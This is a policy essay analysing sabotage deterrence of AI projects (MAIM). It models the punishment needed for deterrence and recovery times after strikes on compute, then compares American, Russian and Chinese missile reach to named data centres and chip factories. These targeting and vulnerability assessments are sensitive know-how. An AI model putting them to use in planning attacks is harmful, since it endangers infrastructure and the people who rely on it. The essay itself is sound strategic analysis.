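# Unequal cyber and strike capability as a limit on deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

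## What is sabotage deterrence, and why does it depend on reach?

Sabotage deterrence means trying to discourage a state from pursuing a dangerous AI project by threatening to disrupt or destroy the project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, proposed an early version in *TIME* in 2023. He argued for an international moratorium on the most advanced systems and wrote that its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Strategists now debate a version from March 2025. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that rival powers hold each other's AI projects at risk of sabotage. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither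 power attacks because the other could still destroy it in reply.

### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from what a rival could do with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning for critics of the original paper. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could answer them, and might even find a way around the nuclear arsenals its rivals now rely on for safety. A lead of a few months might be enough. If AI systems took over AI research entirely and began to design their own successors, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion", the leader could pull far ahead. Promises of peaceful intent would not reassure rivals, and Hendrycks and Khoja give the example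 of Russia hearing such promises from the United States. The developers might also lose control of what they had built, which would endanger every other country, including allies, so a rival has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.

A state with that fear can respond in several ways, which the proposal arranges as an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe steps. Espionage comes first, since a government has to know what its rival is building. Then come covert sabotage (such as degrading the computation that trains a model), open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, analysed the proposal in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The paper gives two reasons for climbing the ladder in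 order. The target gets a chance to back down at each step, and the attacker finds out whether milder measures work before using harsher ones.

A government that expects its rivals to cripple any attempt to build superintelligence has less reason to try, and the same is true of its rivals. Both sides then slow down, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, instead of speeding up as they would in a race.

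Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that the great powers were already approaching this standoff. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the descriptive claim that MAIM is the default state of affairs from the normative claim that governments should try to make it stable, two claims that people in the debate had tended to conflate. He then estimates the probability of the descriptive claim for the case in which the United States leads and China threatens. He puts the chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence at about 70%, the chance that China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war at 60%. Multiplying these gives roughly 25%.

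The second and third of those figures implicitly depend on China's ability to do damage. An attack that China could not carry out would cause no delay, and Delaney's estimate that the United States would back down rests partly on his expectation that a determined China could do fairly effective damage without nuclear weapons.

### Denial, punishment and the conditions for a working threat

Deterrence theorists distinguish denial from punishment. Denial deters by making the project likely to fail. Punishment deters by threatening costs beyond the loss of the project, such as sanctions or attacks on unrelated targets, that would leave the state worse off even if the project succeeded. Most of the MAIM ladder is denial, but the broader hostilities at its top are punishment. MIRI notes that strategists often regard denial as steadier and less likely to escalate, so long as the threatener can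 make the project fail.

Drawing on work by Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, MIRI lists seven conditions that a deterrent threat has to meet:

1. The target cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, the point at which the threatener has warned that it will respond.
2. The threatener can monitor the red line.
3. The threatener can communicate it clearly.
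4. The threatener's capability is credible.
5. The threatener's will is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target stands to gain, on balance, by going ahead.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI finds MAIM weak on nearly all of these and calls the lack of clear, monitorable red lines the major problem. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ambiguous lines can deter too. They point out that no rival has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, although nobody has announced exactly how much damage would bring a military response. Much of the debate has been about this disagreement, which would arise between almost any two rivals. Whether the fourth condition is met, however, depends on which states are involved.

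MIRI distinguishes a state's capability, the technical means to carry out a threat, from its will, the resolve to do so despite the consequences it would face. A state can have one without the other. China, for example, might be able to disable an American data centre but not dare to, for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

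Russia may have a strong motive to sabotage a leading AI project but lack the means. Delaney suggests that it could have more reason than China to do so, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states with weak AI programmes, including Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. However strong its motive, Russia would still need a way to disable an American or Chinese project short of nuclear war, and neither remark shows whether it has one.

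Under pure denial, capability also determines most of the sixth condition, because the target risks only the failure of its project. Suppose a project costs 1 unit, success would be worth 10, and sabotage stops the project with probability *p*. A government that considers only the average outcome goes ahead if 10 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1, so the threat deters it only if *p* is above 0.9. If success is worth 100, *p* has to be above 0.99. In the MAIM argument, the prize is lasting dominance or lasting safety from domination, so the required probability is very high. If the target also faced punishment worth 4 units for going ahead, whether or not the project survived, the threshold in the first case would fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

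Real governments do not calculate like this. MIRI observes that a cautious leadership might give up at much lower odds of failure, and that a frightened one might continue at almost any odds. But the calculation does show the problem facing a state with limited means. If it cannot make the project fail, it has to threaten something else, and then it needs a way to hurt a stronger rival and the willingness to use it.

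Hendrycks and Khoja report a further objection to denial from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. A state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it has little reason to give in. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a government determined to race. The government must spend heavily on protecting its project, and if the threatening states tie their warnings to the riskiest methods, it has a reason to choose safer ones. This is a fair answer, though it claims less than the original proposal did. It also assumes that the threatening states can do enough damage to make the protection worth buying.

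### Where the proposal assumes that states can carry out the threat

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that any attempt to seize a monopoly would invite a debilitating response, and that a state making such an attempt "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". They wrote about competitors in general terms. Taken literally, their claim gives every competitor a veto, but a competitor can only block a project it has some way of reaching.

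The proposal's defenders have been just as general. A supporter commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's post wrote that states are "fully militarily capable of surveilling and crippling rival AI projects", at least where those projects need vast concentrations of compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Hendrycks and Khoja also assert that states can sabotage frontier development. They argue that the hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, that security at most AI laboratories was remarkably lax when they wrote in September 2025, and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Fixing all of this, they add, would take time and money that developers would rather spend on staying competitive.

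These are good reasons to think that AI projects are vulnerable, but they mostly concern the target rather than the attacker. A data centre in the open is exposed only to states whose missiles or aircraft can reach it. Hendrycks and Khoja partly acknowledge this when they write that "well-resourced nations" can get at the laboratories' secrets and that "powerful states" could block the supply of chips.

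Critics also question how much sabotage could achieve. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild destroyed data centres, move training to other sites or put its most important facilities underground. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined project. In tabletop exercises, where players act out a crisis, it found that the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI work and both kept advancing, but more slowly, though it admits that the sample is limited. These doubts apply even to the United States and China, the two states most capable of sabotage, so they must be stronger for other states.

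Almost nobody in this debate has looked beyond the United States and China. MIRI's essay assumes that each of the two both makes and faces threats, and sets aside asymmetric cases and those in which a third state makes the threat. Delaney assumes an American leader and a Chinese saboteur for simplicity, and adds that the game-theoretic logic "applies to any pair of rival countries". The logic may well carry over to other pairs, but not every country has the missiles and hackers to carry out the threat.

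The historical precedents also give little support for a *mutual* standoff. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of German nuclear work in the Second World War. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear development. Neither Iran nor North Korea could have done anything comparable to the American nuclear programme. These cases show that a strong state can sabotage a weaker one's project, sometimes for years. Barnett and Scher write that a stable standoff would require sufficient sabotage capability on each side, and they list how high that capability will be as an open research problem.

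### Reach and the directed pair

*Reach* is a state's ability to disable a given share of a particular rival's AI capacity by any means short of nuclear weapons. A country may be able to hit a neighbour's data centres but not those of a power across an ocean. Cyber reach is reach through computer networks, including access the attacker gained before the crisis began. Kinetic reach is reach by physical attack, with missiles, aircraft, drones or agents on the ground. The definition leaves out nuclear weapons because a threat to use them is a threat of nuclear war, whatever the target. Delaney's ladder does continue past conventional missile strikes to nuclear ones, but he considers the upper steps far less likely than the lower.

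The ability to hack a project and the ability to strike it with missiles are imperfect substitutes. According to *Against racing to AGI*, if the leading projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attack alone, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A state with hackers but no long-range conventional weapons (those without nuclear, chemical or biological warheads) would then lose its threat altogether.

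Governments can also change reach deliberately. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, which would reduce every rival's reach against it. The supporter who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's post wants states to keep their projects vulnerable to one another instead, for instance by leaving data centres unhardened. Barnett and Scher ask how states might expose AI development to sabotage "by the right actors", which raises the question of who would choose those actors.

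Because A may be able to reach B when B cannot reach A, it is useful to analyze *directed pairs*, meaning two states taken in order, with the threatener first. The United States against China is therefore a different directed pair from China against the United States. In nuclear deterrence, each side's restraint depends on the other's ability to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja insist that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, since a state disrupts a rival's project when the project becomes threatening, without waiting to be attacked. A's threat against B's project can therefore work whether or not B could do the same to A. The "mutual" in MAIM thus refers to two separate threats, each of which needs its own evidence.

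For any two states, then, there are three things to find out. Can A reach B's project? Can B reach A's? And does each of them have a project worth hitting, which here means a frontier project, an effort to build AI at or beyond the most capable level yet reached? The main combinations are these:

| Can A reach B? | Can B reach A? | Who has a frontier project? | What sabotage threats could achieve |
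|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both | Each could deter the other |
| Yes | No | Both | One-way deterrence: A could deter B |
| Yes | Yes | Only B | One-way deterrence: A could deter B |
| Yes | No | Only A | Nothing: B has no project to lose and cannot touch A's |
| No | No | Either or both | Nothing |

The last column uses "could" because reach satisfies only one of MIRI's seven conditions, and a state that has reach may still lack the will to use it.

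In the third row, B has the reach to sabotage a frontier project, but A doesn't have one. B can therefore answer A's threat only with punishment, through sanctions or force against something other than AI. If A is much weaker than B, that may be enough to make A drop its threat. The fourth row describes the position of most governments towards the states that lead in AI.

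## How much of a rival's AI capacity must an attacker be able to disable?

The share of a rival's AI capacity that an attacker must be able to disable depends on how badly the rival wants its project and how quickly it could replace what it lost. A simple formula with invented numbers illustrates the first factor.

### The condition for deterrence

The earlier example used a single probability, the chance that sabotage stops the project. Splitting it in two separates the attacker's will from its reach. Let *p* be the chance that a rival attacks, and *s* the chance that an attack defeats the project. Success is worth *V*, the project costs *K*, and an attack also inflicts punishment worth *C*. Stopping counts as zero. A state that considers only the average outcome goes ahead if

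(1 − *p·s*)·*V* > *K* + *p·C*

The left side is the prize multiplied by the chance that the project survives. The right side contains the cost of the project and the punishment, which the state suffers only if the rival attacks. Greater reach raises *s*.

Suppose *V* is 100, *K* is 20, *p* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.5. The project survives with probability 0.55, so going ahead is worth 55 on average and costs 20, and denial alone does not deter the target. The attacker has to add punishment of more than about 39, nearly two-fifths of what superintelligence would be worth to the target.

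With the other numbers fixed, the punishment needed falls steadily as reach improves:

| Chance that an attack defeats the project (*s*) | Punishment needed (*C*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89 |
| 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 39 |
| 0.75 | 14 |
| 0.89 or more | none |

An attacker with no reach would have to threaten harm almost as large as the prize. But reach cannot make up for unwillingness to attack. If the chance of attack drops to 0.5, even an attack that was certain to work would have to be backed by a punishment of 60, because half the time the attacker does not attack.

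*K* includes only money that the state has not yet spent. Near the end of the project, with perhaps 5 units left to pay, the punishment needed at *s* = 0.5 rises from 39 to about 56, so a threat that would have worked at the start can fail in the final year.

### Does losing the project deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja report that Rehman and his RAND colleagues Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt the threat of sabotage would make a state stop, because the state loses its project either way. In the formula, a state that stops ends up with zero, while one that goes ahead and loses its project ends up with −*K* − *C*, where *K* is the money it still had to spend and *C* is the harm from any added punishment. Without punishment, the difference is only *K*, which is small next to the prize and shrinks as the state spends. Once the state has spent everything, it then does best to continue if it has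 any chance of success. The objection is therefore strongest late in the project, when rivals would most want the threat to work.

The RAND objection is weaker against physical attack, because bombing destroys data centres that a government would keep if it gave up on superintelligence. Those data centres have many other uses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An attacker that wanted only denial would therefore inflict some punishment as well, though it is hard to believe that this alone would amount to two-fifths of the value of lasting dominance. Covert cyber sabotage that spoils a training run but leaves the chips intact adds much less punishment,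 so the RAND objection applies to it almost in full.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in part that threats could steer even a determined racer towards safer methods. The formula gives an idea of how strong this effect is. In the example, the risky route is worth 55 before costs. A safer route that cost the same, and that rivals had promised not to sabotage, would be more attractive if it was worth more than 55. If the attacker had little reach and *s* was only 0.1, the safer route would have to be worth more than 91, so even this modest version of the argument needs an attacker that can do serious damage.

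They also argue that a state which hardens its project and continues despite early, limited sabotage reveals its intentions. Its rivals could then justify harsher steps, so both *p* and *C* would rise. In their view, MAIM has to do less than its name suggests, because it only needs to delay superintelligence for some years, until governments can reach a verifiable agreement. They do not believe that a real state would race at all costs if it expected its rivals to escalate, but this is a judgement about how leaders behave and cannot be checked with the formula.

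Two of the objectors have since proposed alternatives that change different terms. Mueller, writing with Frelinger, prefers resilience, which lowers *s* for every attacker. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Restraint and assurance would make stopping more attractive, because a state that stopped would have less reason to fear that its rival was continuing. If this raised the value of stopping by 20 units, the punishment needed in the original example would fall from 39 to about 17.

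### How quickly new chips replace lost ones

Destroying hardware only delays a project, because the owner can buy more. The chance *s* that an attack "defeats" the project is therefore the chance that the delay lasts long enough for the attacker's purpose.

Suppose a country's stock of compute triples every year, and a strike destroys 90% of it but leaves the chip factories running. After *t* years the factories have added 3^*t* − 1 times the original stock, on top of the tenth that survived. The country regains its original stock when 3^*t* = 1.9, so *t* = ln 1.9 / ln 3, or about seven months.

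Growth is now slightly slower than that. World compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and at that rate recovery takes about eight months. Epoch AI also estimates that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Using 2.5 instead of 2.6 adds only about ten days to the recovery time. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

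The share of compute destroyed makes less difference than one might expect. If its stock of compute were growing 2.6-fold a year, a country would recover from losing half of it in five months and from losing all of it in just under nine. Just under nine months is therefore the longest setback that an attack on data centres alone could cause, provided that the chip factories kept running and there was somewhere to install the new chips.

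The delay to the *project* can be shorter still. If the project needs ten times as much compute as the country has today, today's chips are a small part of the total, and losing them causes little delay. Losing the factories causes more delay the more compute the project needs. The table extends the same calculation to other kinds of attack. It assumes 2.6-fold growth, and that the lost factories stay lost while the remaining tenth of production grows at the usual rate.

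| What the attacker destroys | Delay if the project needs today's compute | If it needs twice as much | If it needs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed compute | 8 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| 90% of chip production | none | 21 months | 28 months |
| Both | 29 months | 29 months | 29 months |
| Both, then 90% of new compute as it arrives | 57 months | 57 months | 58 months |

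An attacker that strikes early should therefore target the factories, while one that strikes at the last moment has to hit data centres too. To delay the rival by more than nine months in the final stage, it must also cut off replacements.

These figures leave out several things. New chips need buildings, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a Chinese data centre, puts the average time from starting a building's shell to full operation there at about two years. Recovery in eight months assumes that enough buildings were already under construction and that the attacker spared them. The target could also recover faster than the figures suggest, because better algorithms would let it manage with fewer chips and the government could take over chips now used for other work.

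### The strike model

A quantitative model of strikes on American and Chinese compute includes both of those. It measures progress in *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A method that reaches the same performance with half the training compute doubles effective compute without any new chips.

The model's milestone is the effective compute needed for a superhuman AI researcher or for superintelligence, as defined by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model takes the growth of the world's chip stock from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and most of its information on how the chips are spread across countries and sites from Epoch's databases. Data on China are sparse, so its share comes from separate estimates of supply and demand. These give China about 14% of world compute, which the model lowers to 9% by the time of the strike, on the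 assumption that the United States will have closed off some of China's imports, smuggling and remote access. A strike also slows algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to run experiments. The delay is the difference between the dates at which a country reaches the milestone with and without the attack.

In the *minimal* scenarios, the attacker hits either the largest data centres or the supply chain. Destroying 50 to 90% of current compute would mean hitting a few dozen data centres, and it would barely change the timeline, for the reason given above. The supply chain has fewer than about ten leading chip factories and plants for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. Losing them would probably remove more than 90% of future compute for years. The longest delay from attacking the supply chain is nearly ten times the longest from attacking data centres,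 but it requires attacking early, when governments have the least evidence that the project is dangerous. A later attack would achieve less because, by the time powerful models exist, most of the chips needed to finish the project are already installed.

The *medium* scenario combines the two. The longest delay hardly increases, but the attack stays useful until later in the project, because a country that has lost its installed chips depends more on new ones. In the *maximal* scenario, the attacker first destroys 90% of compute along with the factories, then keeps destroying 90% of whatever comes online each month. This works much better than the other scenarios, but it amounts to a long air war against a nuclear power.

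Even so, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. The chip-only table above shows a delay of nearly five years for a sustained campaign, and algorithmic progress accounts for much of the difference. The model's author suggests thinking of physical strikes as causing a delay of between one and five years across all the scenarios.

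The target can shorten this further by pooling its compute. In the model, the government gives the leading company nine-tenths of the surviving compute and nine-tenths of everything built afterwards, and the company uses all of it for AI research. This almost cancels the effect of the medium strike. As a rough illustration, suppose the leading company holds 15% of the country's compute before the attack and uses 37% of that to serve customers, the proportion the model assumes. Its research then uses about 9.5% of the national total. If a strike destroys 90% of the country's compute and the government gives the company nine-tenths of what remains, the company has 9% of the original total for research, almost as much as before, although the rest of the country's AI industry has collapsed.

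If the attacker hits only the supply chain, pooling can leave the leading project with more compute than it would have had otherwise. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could have this effect if it frightened the US government into nationalising the industry. Ownership of compute is already concentrated enough to make pooling practical. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

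I would not put too much weight on the exact delays, but the assumptions are clear enough to say which way they push.

The model assumes that the target keeps racing during the attack and sticks to its building plans. Private investors and insurers might refuse to pay for data centres that a rival had just shown it could destroy, leaving the government to find the money, which would lengthen the delay. Slower algorithmic progress would also lengthen it, since the three-year ceiling depends on AI systems speeding up AI research as superintelligence approaches. Pooling the surviving chips may also be harder than the model assumes, because an attacker would hit the biggest sites first, leaving chips scattered among smaller ones, and the most capable models are easier to train at large single sites.

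Whether a delay of one to three years is enough depends on what the attacker wants. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Delaney think the United States and China are probably only months apart. A one-year delay could wipe out the leader's advantage over a rival that close behind, provided the rival's own project escaped retaliation. A state with no frontier project cannot use the time to catch up. It can only use it to negotiate, or hope that safety research makes progress. If the attacker wants to prevent superintelligence permanently, *s* is close to zero for every strike in the model.

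The delay caused by an attack might also help the attacker less than it seems. A government that has just lost its data centres to a foreign attack would probably put the next ones in hardened facilities under military control, where rivals would find them harder to monitor. It would also have little reason to trust the attacker or to develop AI slowly.

### American and Chinese targets

The same percentage of a country's AI compute is a much larger amount in the United States than in China. In April 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems worldwide, and China had 15%. On those figures, destroying 90% of China's compute would eliminate the same amount as destroying 18% of America's.

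Individual American sites hold much more compute, however. Analysts usually measure a site's compute in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak speed at low-precision arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI estimates 1.1 million H100-equivalents for SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee from July 2026, and 130,000 for Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in northern China.

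Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is smaller still. In November 2026, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated that it had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, so an attacker would have to destroy about fourteen such sites to remove as much compute as Colossus 2 contains. Epoch AI counts three buildings in operation at Horinger, which opened between June 2025 and August 2026, and expects a fourth to open in late December.

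Epoch AI's list for the start of July 2026 includes just under 40 American sites with a total of nearly 9 million H100-equivalents, though some of these sites were still forecasts when Epoch compiled it. Six sites hold about half of that capacity, and an attacker would have to disable around 25 to reach 90%. The true number of sites needed is higher because the list is incomplete. Even in September 2026, after an expansion to 86 sites, Epoch's explorer covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The missing sites are likely to be smaller on average, so each further percentage point would require more strikes than the last.

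AI capacity is becoming more concentrated in the largest sites. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, somewhat faster than world capacity. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028, more than three times the size of Colossus 2. This concentration helps an attacker that can carry out only a few strikes, though the rival may still replace the capacity it loses.

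Some of the compute that American companies use is in other countries. By the same estimates, OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates could reach 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028. An attacker that struck it would be attacking a third state and would have to contend with that state's air defences and any allies.

Nobody has published a comparable count for China, so the number of sites an American attacker would need to hit is uncertain. The strike model's author expects that China would have to hit considerably more targets than the United States would, and considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible. The evidence for a difference in the number of targets is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because China has much less compute but may have it spread over many sites the size of Horinger. There is better evidence for a difference in how quickly the two countries could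 recover.

American companies buy from the world's most productive chip supply chain, while Chinese companies depend heavily on Huawei, which is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. If China's stock of compute grew by 50% a year, rather than 2.6-fold, replacing a 90% loss would take about 19 months, more than twice as long as at the world rate. The Horinger site is forecast to grow at roughly the slower rate, from 81,000 H100-equivalents now to 141,000 in early 2028, though one site is weak evidence about the whole country.

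China could recover from an attack faster by importing chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The United States can therefore prolong the effect of an attack by refusing to sell replacements. China has no equally strong way to slow an American recovery. It could restrict exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, but the United States could turn to Australia and Canada or expand its own mining. China also could not destroy the Taiwanese factories that supply American companies without hurting itself, because its own developers rely on many of the same chips, bought legally or smuggled.

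## Can the United States, China and Russia strike each other's data centres without nuclear weapons?

The United States could strike data centres in China with conventional weapons, but it would have to risk bombers and submarines. Russia could hit many American sites, although it has few missiles to spare. China has no conventional missile known to reach the largest American sites from Chinese soil, but it can easily reach the factories in Taiwan that make those sites' chips.

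Much of the difference comes from how each country delivers its weapons. A cruise missile flies like a small pilotless aircraft, and a bomber, ship or submarine usually has to carry it most of the way. A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns for a few minutes and then coasts. The largest can cross an ocean, but nearly all of those carry nuclear warheads.

The table compares the main conventional weapons. Most of the Chinese figures come from the Department of War's latest annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The American and Russian figures are commonly published estimates.

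| Weapon | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | B-2, B-52 and B-1: intercontinental, with tankers | Tu-95 and Tu-160: intercontinental | H-6: combat radius of about 3,500 km |
| Cruise missiles from aircraft | About 900 km | 2,500 km or more | About 2,000 km |
| Cruise missiles from submarines | About 1,600 km | 1,500 to 2,500 km | A recent and small capability |
| Ballistic missiles, including those that release a glider | About 2,800 km or more, in small numbers | Up to about 5,500 km | 5,000 to 8,000 km |

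### Russia's reach into the United States

Russia can already strike large portions of the United States with cruise missiles launched from aircraft, ships, submarines or the ground, according to an unclassified assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA, 2025). The agency released the assessment in May 2025 to depict the threats that a sophisticated national missile defence would have to stop, so it had little reason to understate them.

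Geography makes the claim plausible. No point in North America is more than about 1,650 km from the sea, so a submarine with a 2,500 km missile could reach any American data centre from hundreds of kilometres offshore. A bomber with the same missile could hit Seattle from the edge of the Arctic Ocean. The bomber would have to fly as far south as central Canada, or come in from the Pacific, to hit Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI has one of its largest sites.

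Russia is limited more by the number of its missiles than by their range. The agency estimates that Russia has 300 to 600 land-attack cruise missiles. Around 25 sites hold 90% of the American capacity on Epoch AI's list for July 2026. If Russia fired its entire stock at those sites and every missile got through, each site would be hit by 12 to 24. The attack would be devastating, but it would leave Russia with no such missiles for Ukraine or a war with NATO, and it would miss the many smaller sites that the list omits.

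The launchers also have to survive. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked the bases of Russia's strategic bombers with more than 100 drones launched from deep inside Russia, according to *Why Golden Dome for America* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Those bombers would carry cruise missiles towards the United States, and Russia no longer builds the Tu-95, the older of the two main types.

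The missiles would meet little resistance once in the air. CSIS notes that the United States improved its air defences after the attacks of September 2001 but concentrated them over Washington, D.C. Russia would find it harder to get enough bombers and submarines into position without American forces noticing, and without the deployment looking like preparation for nuclear war.

The United States and China can both reach Russia in return. Moscow is about 600 km from NATO territory in Latvia, and about 3,300 km from western Xinjiang, which puts it within range of China's DF-26 ballistic missile. Russian bombers could fire cruise missiles at Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in northern China, without leaving Russian airspace, because it is about 1,100 km from the Russian border. Range therefore matters little between Russia and China. However, Russia's AI industry is too small for the United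 States or China to want to destroy it.

### The DF-27 and the distance to American sites

The DF-27 is the first conventional intercontinental ballistic missile that any country is publicly known to have put into service. *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM and ASBM* (Erickson, 2025) points out that the missile appears in the Pentagon's December 2025 report, which lists its range as 5,000 to 8,000 km and its roles as land-attack and anti-ship. Seven months earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency had written only that China *may* have deployed a conventional glide weapon able to reach Alaska.

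The DF-27's maximum range could be less than 8,000 km. Erickson quotes an earlier Pentagon report that took 5,000 to 8,000 km from official Chinese writings, as the range of a whole class of missiles, not of the DF-27 specifically.

Even the full 8,000 km is not enough for most targets. The shortest path between two points on the globe follows a great circle, and its length is the Earth's radius (about 6,371 km) multiplied by the angle θ between the points, measured in radians from the Earth's centre:

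cos θ = sin φ₁ · sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · cos Δλ

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes and Δλ is the difference in longitude. For Jiamusi, a city in China's far north-east, and Seattle, θ is 66.4 degrees, or 1.158 radians, which gives 7,380 km. The same calculation for other places gives:

| Place | Distance from Jiamusi | Within 8,000 km? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchorage, Alaska | 5,100 km | Yes |
| Honolulu, Hawaii | 6,900 km | Yes |
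| Seattle, Washington | 7,400 km | Yes |
| San Francisco, California | 8,200 km | No |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon's site for Anthropic) | 9,500 km | No |
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | 9,900 km | No |
| Memphis, Tennessee (SpaceX's Colossus 2) | 10,100 km | No |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana (Meta's Hyperion) | 10,300 km | No |

None of the four large AI sites in the table is within the DF-27's range. The missile could reach the Seattle-area headquarters of Microsoft and Amazon, and the cloud data centres of Washington state and northern Oregon, which are about 7,500 to 7,700 km from Jiamusi. Striking these targets would hurt American companies but leave most of their largest training sites untouched.

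The launch point affects whether some West Coast cities are in range. From Tonghua, further south-west, Seattle is 8,030 km away and just out of range. From China's easternmost tip, on the Russian border, San Francisco is about 7,800 km away, which would put several AI companies' headquarters in range. But all four of the large sites in the table are more than 9,000 km from anywhere in China.

Missile defence barely changes this. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to counter intercontinental missiles. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it would run out after eleven. According to CSIS, the system was designed to counter a limited ballistic attack, and current defences are poorly suited to hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre on the way down. The interceptors would be even less useful against the DF-27 if it carries a glider, as the Pentagon has suggested it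 may.

It is also unclear how many DF-27s China has. The Defense Intelligence Agency counts about 600 Chinese hypersonic missiles of all ranges but gives no separate figure for those with the longest range. Some Chinese missiles may also not work. The Department of War links corruption in procurement to malfunctioning lids on missile silos, and China has dismissed several Rocket Force commanders.

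China's H-6 bomber could not reach the largest American data centres, even from a Russian airfield. With its CJ-20 cruise missile, it can hit targets 4,000 to 5,500 km from its base, which is enough for Anchorage but not for Seattle. Flying from Anadyr, in Russia's far north-east, would put Seattle in range at about 4,000 km, but Memphis is about 6,600 km away. Chinese and Russian bombers have already flown together near Alaska, and in July 2024 a joint patrol entered the state's air defence identification zone for the first time. But the Department of War describes lasting mistrust between Beijing and Moscow, and Russia would risk retaliation on its own territory by helping with a Chinese attack.

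China's remaining option is to strike from submarines or ships. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in 2025 that China was beginning to field cruise missiles able to threaten Alaska, Hawaii and the West Coast, and that a vessel closer to shore could hit targets further inland. A submarine just off southern California with a 2,000 km missile could in principle reach Abilene but not Memphis, and it would first have to cross the Pacific undetected. In *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), who interviewed military operators with direct experience of Chinese forces, call submarine warfare a critical weakness of the Chinese navy. They also expect the navy to struggle to sustain operations in distant seas, where it has few bases.

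The Department of War judges that Chinese strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (2,800 to 3,700 km), far short of the DF-27's maximum range. But this estimate is for a war against American forces, many of which would be moving. According to Jones and colleagues, China is particularly weak against targets it has not planned for in advance. Data centres are fixed and easy to find, so China would probably do better against American data centres than against American ships at a similar distance.

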